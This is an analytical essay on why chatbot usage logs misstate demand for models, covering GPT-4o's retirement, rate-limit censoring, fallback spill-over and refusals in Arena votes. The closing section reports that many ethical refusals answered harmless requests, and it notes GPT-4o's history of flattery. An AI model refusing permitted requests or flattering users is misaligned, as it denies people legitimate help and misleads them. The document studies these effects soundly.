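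That assumption is doubtful here. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December, the same date as the release note about the router, and BGR's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Week* (2025) reports that premium plans got the new models first. Subscribers also kept the router, while free users lost it and got a new default model. An analyst would need to compare the groups only in weeks when both had GPT-5.2, and even then they might react to it differently.

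Counting the free users who selected Thinking afterwards would add little evidence about their preferences. When free users last had to ask for reasoning models, under 1% used them each day, so inertia alone would predict a return to about that level. Much the same applies to the Think button that OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* announced for free users in August 2026. Its accompanying screen offers a paid upgrade alongside deeper reasoning, which may deter some people. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* doubted that such controls help much, since users had largely ignored the model switcher.

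### GPT-4o after it lost the default

GPT-4o's provider used the model's usage share to justify retiring it. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that ChatGPT offered the model for 641 days from its release in May 2024 and made it the default for the first 451. Users' tendency to stay with the default therefore contributed a lot to both its enormous early use and its later decline.

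Altman had said that OpenAI would watch usage after bringing GPT-4o back in August 2025. What followed was a poor test of demand, because OpenAI kept changing the conditions:

| Date | What OpenAI did | Likely effect on GPT-4o's share |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o | Fell to zero |
| From 8 August | Brought GPT-4o back for subscribers and announced higher GPT-5 limits for Plus | Free users stayed at zero, and subscribers had to select it |
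| September | Started sending sensitive messages to other models | Fewer answers came from GPT-4o, and some users had less reason to select it |
| November and December | Released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with more control over tone | Some users may have found a replacement they liked |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced the retirement and the 0.1% figure | |
| 13 February 2026 | Withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Fell to zero, except in some business accounts |

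Only the November and December releases gave users a better alternative to compare with GPT-4o. The others changed who could use GPT-4o, how much effort it took to use, or what users got when they selected it.

The safety routing affected the people who cared most about the model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the system could switch models mid-chat, one message at a time, when the conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Wu notes that OpenAI had announced earlier that month that such routing would apply regardless of which model the user had first selected. From October, OpenAI sent messages from people in acute distress to GPT-5 Instant if they had selected a non-reasoning model such as GPT-4o.

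If someone selects GPT-4o and sends 20 messages, but the system routes 6 of them to GPT-5, a count of people who selected GPT-4o still includes this user, while a count of GPT-4o's answers includes only 14. OpenAI said that 0.1% of users were "still choosing" GPT-4o, which suggests it counted selections, so the routing probably didn't lower the figure directly. It could have lowered it indirectly, because people who valued GPT-4o for emotional conversations had little reason to keep selecting it once they found that another model kept answering them.

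OpenAI had a serious reason for the routing: it wanted to give people in distress better answers. But the usage figure doesn't show how many people had lost interest in GPT-4o and how many had stopped getting it when they wanted it.

### What 0.1% of users means

In January 2026, most of the people in the denominator of GPT-4o's usage share were free users, who could not choose the model even if they preferred it. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers had the model selector at the time, and that some older models required a more expensive plan than others.

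The number of subscribers has to come from another source. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in November 2025 that about 35 million people, roughly 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, had paid for Plus or Pro in July. If 5% of users could select GPT-4o, then 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who could. If free use had outgrown subscriptions so much that only 2.5% of users could select it, the share would be 4%.

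| Share of users who could select GPT-4o | Share of those users who chose it each day |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 2.5% | 4% |

The table includes a row for 10% because OpenAI gave a daily figure, while the 5% refers to weekly users. Subscribers probably use ChatGPT on more days than free users do. If they were twice as likely to use it on a given day, they would make up 9.5% of that day's users, and GPT-4o's share among them would be about 1%. Because of rounding, a published 0.1% could also be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, so the 2% in the table could be between 1% and 3%.

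A daily count also misses occasional use. Someone who wrote fiction with GPT-4o every Sunday would be counted on only one day in seven. The share of subscribers who used it at least once a week, or once a month, must have been higher than the daily share, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much higher.

None of these figures shows that GPT-4o was popular. Even at 4%, at least 96% of the people who could have selected it on a given day did not, but many of them may never have considered it. If 2% of subscribers used GPT-4o and half of all subscribers compared it with the default, then 4% of those who compared them chose GPT-4o. If only a tenth compared them, 20% of those who did chose it. The usage share is the fraction of subscribers who compared the models multiplied by the fraction of those who then chose GPT-4o, so it can't determine either fraction on its own.

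Before the router, 7% of Plus users selected a reasoning model on a given day, which is not very far above the 1% to 4% for GPT-4o. OpenAI blamed the menu rather than concluding that subscribers had no use for reasoning, and it built a router to bring people to those models. Altman said that the company hated the model picker as much as its users did. There may have been good reasons to treat the two cases differently, since reasoning models solved problems that the default could not, but low selection can't have been one of them, because few users selected either from the menu.

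Whether 0.1% is the right number depends on the decision. The share of all users is the right measure for estimating how many people a retirement would disrupt on a given day. If the base was the 800 million weekly users that Altman announced in October 2025, that share is about 800,000 people. To estimate how much computing capacity a retirement would free, OpenAI would need GPT-4o's share of requests, weighted by the computation each one uses. The 0.1% figure is misleading as a measure of how many people would want GPT-4o if they could have it.

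### OpenAI's reasons and the protest

OpenAI also gave reasons other than the 0.1% figure for retiring GPT-4o. It said it had restored the model because some Plus and Pro users needed more time to move their work, such as creative brainstorming, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Their feedback then shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more support for creative work and let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. After making those improvements, OpenAI wanted to concentrate on the models most people used.

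This is a reasonable argument, and a better one than the usage share. If the successors do what people valued in GPT-4o, keeping the old model running has little benefit. OpenAI also had reason for concern apart from demand, because GPT-4o had a history of flattery. Wu notes that OpenAI had named a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5. People can strongly prefer a model that is bad for them, but OpenAI did not give this concern as a reason in January.

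OpenAI has the data to test the claim about successors. It could check what happened to the subscribers who regularly selected GPT-4o in September 2025 and still had it on their menu in January. These people knew about the model and had considered it, so their behaviour is much closer to a preference. If 80 in 100 had moved to GPT-5.2 and stayed there, the new model had probably replaced the old one for them. If 80 in 100 were still selecting GPT-4o, the 0.1% was a small but settled group for whom GPT-5.2 was not a replacement. The overall share is consistent with either result, and so is OpenAI's statement that the "vast majority of usage" had shifted to GPT-5.2, because GPT-5.2 was the default.

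People who protested under the hashtag #keep4o said directly why they wanted GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 13% described practical dependence, such as work built around GPT-4o's habits, and about 27% described emotional attachment. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent alternative.

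That last group contradicts OpenAI's account of the successors, at least for the people who posted, but it can't show how common their view was. Subscribers who tried GPT-5.2 and liked it had no reason to write #keep4o, so selecting posts by that hashtag excluded the people whose experience would support OpenAI. Lai's posts also came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's from 6,270 that averaged nearly ten posts each. If 800,000 people were selecting GPT-4o, Wu's accounts would equal less than 1% of that number even if each belonged to a different current user.

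The protest also partly reflected anger at the removal itself. Lai found that 27.7% of posts mentioning a loss of choice also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Much of the difference came from 31 posts with words such as "forced", so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, if people resent losing an option, removing a model will increase protest, even among people who seldom used it. The posts Wu studied peaked around the final retirement in February, when, by OpenAI's count, hardly anyone was selecting the model.

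OpenAI's figure understates demand for GPT-4o because the total includes hundreds of millions of people who had no access to it. The hashtag overstates demand because it was used almost entirely by people who cared enough to campaign. Averaging the two would not give the true level of demand. The hashtag is more useful for learning what a replacement has to do well, and the usage figure is more useful for estimating how many people a withdrawal would affect.

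Some use of GPT-4o continued outside the ordinary menu. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using it in Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task) until 3 April 2026. Developers could also still use it through the API. OpenAI did not say whether the 0.1% included people who used GPT-4o through a Custom GPT without picking it from the menu.

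### Retirements with and without a usage test

OpenAI still cites usage for some retirements. In November 2026 it announced the end of two older voice modes in ChatGPT. *Примітки до релізу*, the Ukrainian edition of its release notes, gives as a reason that practically everyone who talks to ChatGPT now uses GPT-Live, the voice model introduced in July. The reader needs to know whether GPT-Live was the default and whether people could easily switch back. If it was the default and few people knew how to switch, we would expect practically everyone to use it even if it were only slightly better. The notes also say that video and screen sharing will keep running on the old mode until GPT-Live can handle them.

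Other retirements follow a schedule set in advance. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, it said GPT-5.1 would stay on a legacy menu for paying users for three months, and it withdrew GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026. OpenAI set that period before anyone could have measured how many people would keep using the old model.

The retirement of GPT-5.6 in November 2026 follows a similar rule. OpenAI retires models that are two generations old to free computing capacity for newer ones. A provider can apply this rule without estimating demand, so its own defaults and plan restrictions don't affect the decision. The drawback is that it retires a model with many devoted users on the same schedule as one that nobody selects.

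Users also objected to this retirement. *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans of GPT-5.6 considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. To check that, OpenAI would have to compare the two models' answers to the same requests. Usage after the switch can't show which model people prefer, because they will move to GPT-6.2 either way.

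## Estimating demand when usage is capped

To decide how much computing capacity a model needs, a provider has to know how many requests people would send, but rate limits hide part of that number.

Suppose a provider caps a model at 50 messages a week, and five users want to send 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150. The log will show 10, 20, 40, 50 and 50. The users sent an average of 34 messages, but they wanted to send an average of 60.

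The cap censors demand, so the last two users look identical in the log even though one wanted almost twice as many messages as the other. The heaviest user accounts for 100 of the 130 missing messages, because the cap removes the most messages from the users who want the most.

The cap leaves some statistics unchanged, including the median (40) and the share of users who want more than 30 messages (60%). These may be all a provider needs to choose an allowance that suits most people. But a provider needs to know total demand to plan capacity, and the log misses 43% of it.

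A usage log can miss a lot of demand even when few users reach the cap. When Anthropic announced weekly limits in July 2025, it estimated that they would apply to less than 5% of subscribers and said that one user on a $200 plan had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Suppose that 95 of 100 subscribers want 20 units of usage each and the other 5 want 400 each. A cap of 100 units per subscriber affects only 5% of them, but the log omits 1,500 of the 3,900 units that all subscribers want, or 38%.

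### What the limits count

To correct for a cap, an analyst has to know what it was and who reached it. That was fairly simple in June 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* listed a limit of 160 messages every three hours for Plus and Go subscribers. But many limits no longer count messages. 9to5Google (2026) reported that on 20 May 2026 Google switched its Gemini app to limits based on prompt complexity, the features used and chat length. Anthropic's paid plans have five-hour and weekly limits, and some have a separate weekly limit for Fable. How fast subscribers use up their allowance depends on the model, effort level and conversation length.

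OpenAI estimates that a five-hour window in Work and Codex on the Plus plan covers 5 to 45 messages with GPT-6 Astra, or 350 to 3,000 with GPT-6 Luna. If equal numbers of subscribers used their whole window on each model, Luna would receive about 70 times as many messages. The percentage of the allowance used is therefore a better measure of demand than the number of messages. For example, one subscriber might reach the cap after 6 long messages while another sends 18 short ones and uses 40% of the allowance.

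The published limit may also differ from the one a user had. OpenAI gave eligible subscribers one saved reset on 3 September 2026 and another on 4 September, each of which they could use to refill their allowance. It then refilled their allowance automatically on 7 September. Some subscribers can also buy resets. An analyst who applied the standard weekly limit to that period would wrongly count some capped users as having stopped by choice.

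A five-hour limit may only delay requests. Someone who reaches it at noon may ask the same question at three o'clock, and adding an estimate of "lost" requests would then count that question twice. Retail researchers similarly distinguish between customers who wait for an out-of-stock item and those who give up. Delays within a week don't change the weekly total, so the weekly total is a safer basis for estimating demand than five-hour totals.

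### Corrections from airlines and shops

Airlines have the same problem. They can't sell more tickets once a flight or fare sells out, so past bookings can understate demand (*Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure*, 2026). Airlines cause part of this gap themselves, because they use demand forecasts to limit cheap bookings, and those limits then distort the data needed for the next forecast (*A comparison of unconstraining methods to improve revenue management systems*, 2007). Researchers call the corrections *unconstraining* methods, which Guo, Xiao and Li (2012) survey in *Unconstraining Methods in Revenue Management Systems*.

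The simplest correction is to discard the capped records. But users usually reach the cap because their demand is high, which breaks the assumption that the capped users or weeks are otherwise like the rest. In the example, discarding the capped records leaves 10, 20 and 40, which average 23, further from 60 than the uncorrected 34. Discarding makes sense when something unrelated to demand, such as an outage, interrupted usage.

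Another approach is to assume a shape for the distribution of demand and estimate how much capped users would have used without the cap. *Expectation-maximisation* replaces each hidden value with the value expected under the current estimate of the distribution, then recalculates the estimate from the completed data, repeating both steps until the estimate stabilises.

Suppose that demand follows an exponential distribution, in which larger values are increasingly rare. However much someone has already used, the additional amount they are expected to want equals the overall average. A user stopped at 50 messages is therefore expected to want 50 plus the average. Starting from the log's average of 34, the estimate for each capped user is 84 messages, and the new average is (10 + 20 + 40 + 84 + 84) / 5, or 47.6.

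| Round | Average at the start | Estimate for each capped user | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 84 | 47.6 |
| 2 | 47.6 | 97.6 | 53.0 |
| 3 | 53.0 | 103.0 | 55.2 |
| Final | 56.7 | 106.7 | 56.7 |

The estimate settles at 56.7, close to the true 60. For an exponential distribution, dividing the total recorded use by the number of users who stayed below the cap gives the same result directly (170 / 3 = 56.7).

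The close match is partly luck. If the heaviest user had wanted 1,500 messages instead of 150, the log and the estimate would have been the same, but the true average would have been 330. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed distribution. A Pareto distribution, which allows for a few extremely heavy users, gives an infinite average when fitted to the same five records. We can't tell from the log which distribution is right, because it records nothing above 50 messages. Anthropic's subscriber with tens of thousands of dollars of usage suggests that the exponential distribution may underestimate heavy use.

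*Censored regression*, or the Tobit model, applies the same idea to demand that changes over time or differs between groups. The usual version assumes that demand is normally distributed around the predicted level and that the analyst knows the cap. Pedregal and Trapero (2024), in *Censored Data Forecasting*, simulated a shop that restocked daily for a year and set its stock from its own sales forecasts. An ordinary forecast became less accurate when the shop aimed to meet demand on fewer days, because it ran out more often and missed more sales. The Tobit forecasts were equally accurate whether the target was 80% or 99% of days. Because the demand was simulated, the test can't show how well the method works for chatbot users.

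Pedregal and Trapero also improved the forecasts by using hourly sales. They built on earlier work that used the hourly pattern on days without shortages to estimate demand after a shelf was empty. The same method can be applied to a weekly message cap. Suppose that subscribers who stay under the cap send 40% of their messages by Wednesday night. If another subscriber reaches the cap of 50 messages by then, their estimated demand for the whole week is 50 / 0.4, or 125 messages. This assumes that capped users spread their work over the week as others do, which would be wrong for someone with a Wednesday deadline.

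*Survival curves*, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can be estimated without assuming a shape for the distribution of demand. The curve shows the fraction of users who want more than a given number of messages. In the example, it falls to 80% at 10 messages, 60% at 20 and 40% at 40, and it ends at 50 because no record goes further. The curve alone shows only that average demand is at least 34 messages.

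Users with a higher cap can extend the curve. Suppose five more users have a cap of 100 messages and the log shows 15, 30, 60, 70 and 100. Half of all ten users wanted at least 50 messages. Three users sent more than 50, and one of them wanted more than 70, so an estimated third of that half, or 17% of all users, wanted more than 70. This assumes that the users stopped at 50 would have continued like those with the higher cap. Anthropic's Max plans allow 5 or 20 times as much usage per session as Pro, but many people presumably buy Max because they expect to use Claude heavily, so using their records would overestimate Pro subscribers' demand above the Pro cap.

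Raising the cap for the same people avoids that problem. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026), subscribers on eligible plans automatically got 50% more weekly usage from 13 May. If those who had reached the old limit used all of the extra allowance, they wanted at least 50% more. But the five-hour limits stayed the same and could still have restricted usage. Anthropic also released Fable 5 on 9 June, so only the first four weeks are unaffected by that launch.

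Usage data can be just as hard to interpret after a cap is removed. When OpenAI announced unlimited text chats for free users in August 2026, it scheduled the Think button for the same week and a new default model for the week before. A rise in free usage could have come from any of these three changes.

### When a smaller model gets the credit

Capped users often continue with a smaller model, and the log records the extra usage under that model, an effect called *spill-over*. OpenAI documented in August 2025 that once GPT-5 users reached their limits, a mini version of each model handled their remaining queries.

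If all five users in the example want the main model but continue with the mini after 50 messages, the main model answers 170 messages and the mini 130. The mini has a 43% usage share, although nobody preferred it. If the provider lowers the cap to 30, the main model answers 120 messages and the mini 180. This change alone raises the mini's share to 60% and makes it look like the more popular model.

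The mini also receives an unusual mix of requests. With the cap at 50, all of its traffic comes from the two heaviest users, and only after they have sent 50 messages. Its success rate on that traffic may differ from the rate it would have if it served everyone.

Changes to the fallback rule can look like changes in user preferences. Until 9 September 2026, ChatGPT Voice switched Plus and Pro subscribers to GPT-Live mini when they reached their limit. OpenAI then ended that switch and gave Go subscribers GPT-Live mini instead of GPT-Live-1. The first change would lower GPT-Live mini's usage and the second would raise it, even if no subscriber's preferences changed.

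Requests that spill over to a weaker model also help to estimate the hidden demand. In the example, the 130 messages sent to the mini model are exactly what the cap removed from the main model's total. In practice, this count underestimates demand when people stop instead of using the weaker model, and overestimates it when they repeat questions that the weaker model answered badly.

OpenAI's *Luna Reserve in Codex and ChatGPT Work* describes a fallback that could help measure how many people stop when they reach a usage cap. Selected Plus and Pro accounts can continue with GPT-5.6 Luna after they use up their regular allowance. If OpenAI picked these accounts at random, comparing them with accounts that lack the fallback would show how much work continues on a smaller model. If it picked them based on how they use the product, the two groups would differ even without the fallback.

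### Users who hold back before the limit

People who know about a limit may save messages for when they need them most. Providers encourage this. Anthropic advises users who want to control costs to plan intensive work around the five-hour windows and use its cheaper Haiku or Sonnet models for most tasks. OpenAI suggests lowering reasoning effort to make an allowance last longer.

The standard corrections miss this rationing because they treat every user below the cap as having got all they wanted. Suppose the user who wants 80 messages cuts back to 45 to avoid running out. The logged counts are now 10, 20, 40, 45 and 50, and only the last user appears capped. The raw average barely changes, from 34 to 33, but the exponential estimate falls from 56.7 to 41, even though average demand is still 60.

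Raising a usage limit can reveal that subscribers were rationing their use to stay under it. If subscribers who usually stopped at 90% of their old allowance use more after the increase, the old limit was probably limiting their use even though they never reached it.

Reset times provide another test. Anthropic assigns each account a fixed time for its weekly reset, so on any given Tuesday some subscribers are about to get a new allowance and others have most of the week to go. If reset times are unrelated to people's working habits, a rise in usage just before the reset suggests that subscribers had been saving their allowance. Some of the rise could also come from subscribers making requests they would not have made without a limit, to use up an allowance that was about to expire.

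### How capacity can spiral down

Uncorrected usage figures become more harmful when a provider uses them to set the next limit. In the simplest case, the provider sets next week's capacity equal to this week's recorded use:

**next week's capacity = the smaller of this week's demand and this week's capacity**

Capacity can never rise under this rule. A quiet week lowers it, and a busy week can't raise it again because the log doesn't show the requests above the cap. In this example, demand averages 100 and has no downward trend:

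| Week | Demand | Capacity set to last week's use | Capacity set to last week's use plus 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 90 | 99 |
| 3 | 80 | 90 | 109 |
| 4 | 120 | 80 | 88 |
| 5 | 100 | 80 | 97 |
| 6 | 100 | 80 | 106 |

The extra 10% lets capacity recover, because the provider adds more when users fill it. Correcting the recorded use for censoring would also help. In Pedregal and Trapero's simulation, stock levels set with the ordinary forecast kept falling after shortages, which the Tobit model was designed to avoid. They note that a real inventory manager would step in before stock fell that far.

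Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, studied a less obvious version. An airline sells the same seats at a full fare and a low fare, and reserves some of them for full-fare customers. It estimates full-fare demand from past sales, but ignores that some customers who would pay the full fare buy at the low fare when they can. When the airline offers more low-fare seats, it sells fewer at full fare, concludes that full-fare demand is low, and offers even more low-fare seats.

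Eijken (2009), in *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, gives the example of an airline with 60 seats per flight and 50 customers, who would all pay 400 but will buy a ticket for 100 if one is available. At first the airline reserves all 60 seats for the full fare and earns 20,000. It sees 50 full-fare customers, so it reserves 50 seats on the next flight and offers the other 10 at the lower fare. Now it sees only 40 full-fare customers, so it later reserves 40 seats. By the 257th flight everyone pays 100, and revenue has fallen by 75%.

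When every customer is flexible like this, and the airline reserves no more seats than the plane has, the observed full-fare demand is:

**seats reserved − (total seats − total customers)**

In Eijken's example, the flight has 10 empty seats, so observed full-fare demand is 10 below the number of reserved seats until it reaches zero. If there are exactly as many customers as seats, the number reserved stays the same. If there are more customers than seats, it rises until it matches demand. But it can rise only if the airline also counts the people it turned away, because the number of full-fare tickets sold can't exceed the number of reserved seats.

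But counting everyone doesn't prevent the fall. Eijken's airline observes all 50 customers and still ends up selling only cheap tickets, because it wrongly assumes full-fare demand doesn't depend on how many cheap seats it offers. Better forecasting from the same data doesn't help either. In an earlier abstract with the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) simulated an airline with 100 seats and a mix of flexible and inflexible customers. Reserving 95 seats would have been best, but the airline's mistaken model gave 70. As the airline kept updating the model with new sales, that number fell to the worst possible level.

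The problem disappears if customers never switch between fares and the airline observes all full-fare demand, because its assumption is then correct. If customers do switch, the airline has to include switching in its model. Eijken tested one such method in simulations, and it reduced the spiral but did not eliminate it.

The same feedback loop could arise at a chatbot provider if users preferred a large model but accepted a small one whenever the product offered it, for instance as the default. If the provider set the large model's capacity from its recorded use, each request moved to the small model would lower that use and seem to justify moving more, even without any retraining.

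Recent changes in limits don't look like such a spiral. Besides Anthropic's temporary 50% increase, OpenAI lifted the five-hour limit for some paid plans in July 2026, according to Android Authority (2026). In October, it doubled the Work and Codex allowance on two Pro plans. Providers can see when their servers are full and have to compete for subscribers, so they have reasons to raise limits even when the usage log gives them none. But a rise in overall allowances could still hide a spiral for a single model within a shared allowance.

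### What to log when someone reaches a limit

Providers can avoid much of this guesswork by recording what users do when they reach the limit. Blocked attempts are the most direct evidence of hidden demand, but counting every attempt overstates demand when someone presses "send" four times for the same request. Grouping repeated attempts corrects this, but the count will still miss people who see a warning and close the app without trying to send anything.

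The log should also record when the user reached the limit and what their allowance was at that moment, including any resets. The analyst needs the time to estimate the rest of the user's demand from the weekly pattern, and the allowance to tell reliably who was capped. To study rationing, they also need to know when the product warned users that they were running low.

Finally, the provider should record what the user did after reaching the limit. If they returned after the reset with the same request, the limit only delayed it. If they continued with a smaller model, the log should link those requests to the model they originally selected. If they bought credits or a reset, the purchase is stronger evidence of demand than a request that costs them nothing extra. If they left, they may have finished their work or gone to a competitor, and a short question when they next open the app could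 help the provider find out which.

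## Accounting for refused and blocked requests

When a rate limit stops people from sending requests, analysts can't tell from the log how many more they would have sent. Refused requests usually do appear in the log, but without the answers analysts would need to judge the model's quality. Refusals also lose the model votes when people compare two answers, and they can change what users ask next and whether they stay. Analysts have to handle these effects separately, because a model that gives very good answers can still lose votes and users by refusing too often.

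### What bail and lending records leave out

When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have fled or committed another crime, so the records contain outcomes only for people who were released. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases get an outcome, or label. A program trained on these records learns how often defendants flee or commit another crime among those a judge considered safe to release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) distinguishes this from how likely any given defendant is to do so.

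Lenders have the same problem because they never see whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid a loan. Credit analysts try to estimate this with methods they call *reject inference*. A simple version fits a formula to approved applicants and uses it to predict how rejected ones would have repaid. The prediction is sound if approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded income and credit history are equally likely to repay. It is too optimistic if loan officers rejected some people for good reasons they didn't record.

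D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with such data for a company that made very small loans. Where the program was stricter than the loan officers, its decisions were easy to check because the company had made those loans and knew who had repaid. Where the program was more lenient, its decisions couldn't be checked because the company hadn't made the loans. Analysts can estimate the missing outcomes, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method rests on assumptions nobody can verify.

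*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier work that assumes a bad outcome whenever several decision-makers consistently reject a case. This common assumption is reasonable for bail, where judges try to predict the same outcome the researcher wants to know, but it transfers badly to chatbots. A safety filter is designed to predict danger, while the analyst wants to know how good the answer would be. A chemistry question, for example, may be dangerous because the model would answer it well.

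It also matters whether a filter or the model itself refused the request. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that a defendant's release can similarly depend on two decisions, the judge's in setting bail and the defendant's in paying it. If a filter blocked the request, the provider can run the model on the stored request and have reviewers grade the answer without sending it to anyone, whereas a court can't test a defendant's release without releasing the defendant. If the model refused, the refusal was its answer, and the provider would have to run the request again or alter the model to get another.

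### Worst and best cases

Without such a test, an analyst can still calculate how much the refused requests could matter. If *s* is the share of all requests that the model answered satisfactorily and *r* is the share that ended in a refusal, then:

***s* ≤ share the model could have satisfied ≤ *s* + *r***

The lower limit assumes that every missing answer would have been bad, and the upper limit assumes that every one would have been good. In the example of the thousand requests, 720 reached the main model, 36 of those ended in a refusal, and 547 got a satisfactory answer. The model could therefore have satisfied between 547 and 583 of the 720, or 76% to 81%. The true figure is 80%. If a rival refused nothing and satisfied 78% of the same requests, we could not tell from the log which model gives better answers.

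A range of five points is fairly narrow, but the range for a single subject can be far wider. Suppose the filter blocks 60 of 100 biology requests and the model answers 32 of the other 40 well. Its success rate on biology could be anything from 32% to 92%, depending on how many of the blocked requests it would have answered well.

The range is narrower when the decision concerns a new filter. In a commentary on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, D'Amour explains that the uncertainty comes only from cases the old system rejected and the new one would accept. If the old filter blocks 5% of all requests, and both filters would block 2%, the unknown answers amount to 3% of traffic. If the new filter would block everything the old one blocks, there are no unknown answers, because the log already contains the model's answer to every request the new filter would let through.

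### How a second filter helps

Some judges release more defendants than others, and courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random. Researchers use this to test prediction programs with a method called *contraction*. They start with the defendants a lenient judge released and have the program pick the riskiest to detain until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. They then check whether fewer of the remaining defendants get into trouble than of those the stricter judge released. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* reports that programs outperformed some judges on this test.

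Two filters can narrow the range for a chatbot in a similar way. Suppose a provider assigns biology requests at random to filter A or filter B, and the same model answers whatever gets through. For every 100 requests, the log shows:

| | Good answers | Bad answers | Blocked | Possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 58 | 2 | 40 | 58% to 98% |
| Filter B | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50% to 70% |
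| Both logs together | at least 58 | at least 30 | | 58% to 70% |

Because the requests were split between the filters at random, what one group's log shows also applies to the other group. Filter A's log shows that the model can answer at least 58 in 100 requests well, and filter B's log shows that it answers at least 30 badly, so the share it can answer well is between 58 and 70 in 100. D'Amour describes this combination for lending, where it gives a narrower range than the more lenient policy alone. Combining the logs helps only if the filters make different mistakes. If filter B let through everything that filter A did, A's log would add nothing.

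A provider can narrow the range further because it can rerun both filters on every stored request, whereas nobody can ask a judge to decide an old case again. Suppose at least one filter lets through 90 of the 100 requests, and the model answers 60 of those well. The result is then unknown for only 10 requests, so the share of all requests that the model would answer well is between 60% and 70%.

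*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that web versions of chatbots moderate content more strictly than the API to what is supposedly the same model. Comparing usage logs from the two wouldn't isolate the effect of stricter moderation, because developers who use the API ask different things from people chatting on a website. An evaluator would have to send the same test requests to both.

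Neither approach reveals anything about requests that every filter blocks. Bail researchers have the same problem with defendants whom even the most lenient judges detain. *Man and machine* (2026) describes simulations under several assumptions about the unrecorded reasons for those detentions. An evaluator can do the same for the last 10 biology requests and check whether any plausible assumption changes the decision.

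### What a refusal costs in votes

In a side-by-side comparison, the user sees a refusal next to the other model's answer. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured the effect of refusals on Chatbot Arena (now Arena), using 49,938 comparisons, each with one request and two answers. The paperה distinguishes an *ethical refusal*, which cites safety, law or morality, from a *technical refusal*, which cites a limitation, such as having no access to today's gold price. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. The classifier was right about 88% of the time on answers held back for testing.

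| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Voters chose ethical refusals about a quarter as often as standard answers. These refusals won only 4% of the time against standard answers. The gap in win rates grew from 28 to 37 percentage points when Pasch adjusted for which models were competing and for the length and wording of their answers, so weak models do not seem to explain it.

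About 70% of the ethical refusals were replies to requests that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag, such as lighthearted jokes or cheating in video games. These refusals won 7% of their comparisons, against 11% for refusals of flagged requests. So voters were somewhat more forgiving when a request was clearly harmful, but still rarely preferred the refusal. Arena's volunteers may not resemble ordinary users. Their votes also don't include reasons, so it is unclear whether they disliked the lack of an answer or the lecture that came with it.

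AI judges, which many developers use in place of human voters, rated the same ethical refusals more favourably. GPT-4o picked them in 31% of the comparisons that included them and Llama 3 70B in 27%, against 8% for people. Part of the gap arose because the AI judges declared fewer ties, which raised the win rate of every kind of answer. Even so, GPT-4o chose ethical refusals about two-thirds as often as standard answers, and Llama just over half as often. Both also preferred ethical refusals to technical ones, unlike people, who preferred the technical ones. If a provider replaced its human voters with GPT-4o, its model would be penalised less for refusing, even though neither the model nor its users had changed.

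### How the mix of requests sets the rank

Suppose a model wins 55% of comparisons when it answers and 12% when it refuses. Its overall win rate is a weighted average of the two, like the mixed scores for Fable 5 and its fallback. The model wins 50.7% overall if it refuses 10% of the time, and 46.4% if it refuses 20% of the time. A rival that never refuses and always wins 49% would rank above it once refusals exceed about 14%. A platform could therefore reverse their ranking by attracting users who ask riskier questions.

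Publishing a model's win rate when it answers, its win rate when it refuses and its refusal rate would let readers calculate the overall win rate for their own requests. An accounting firm that expects refusals on 1% of its requests would get 54.6% and choose the first model. As with Fable 5's untouched tasks, the 55% win rate on answered requests should be compared with the rival's score on the same requests.

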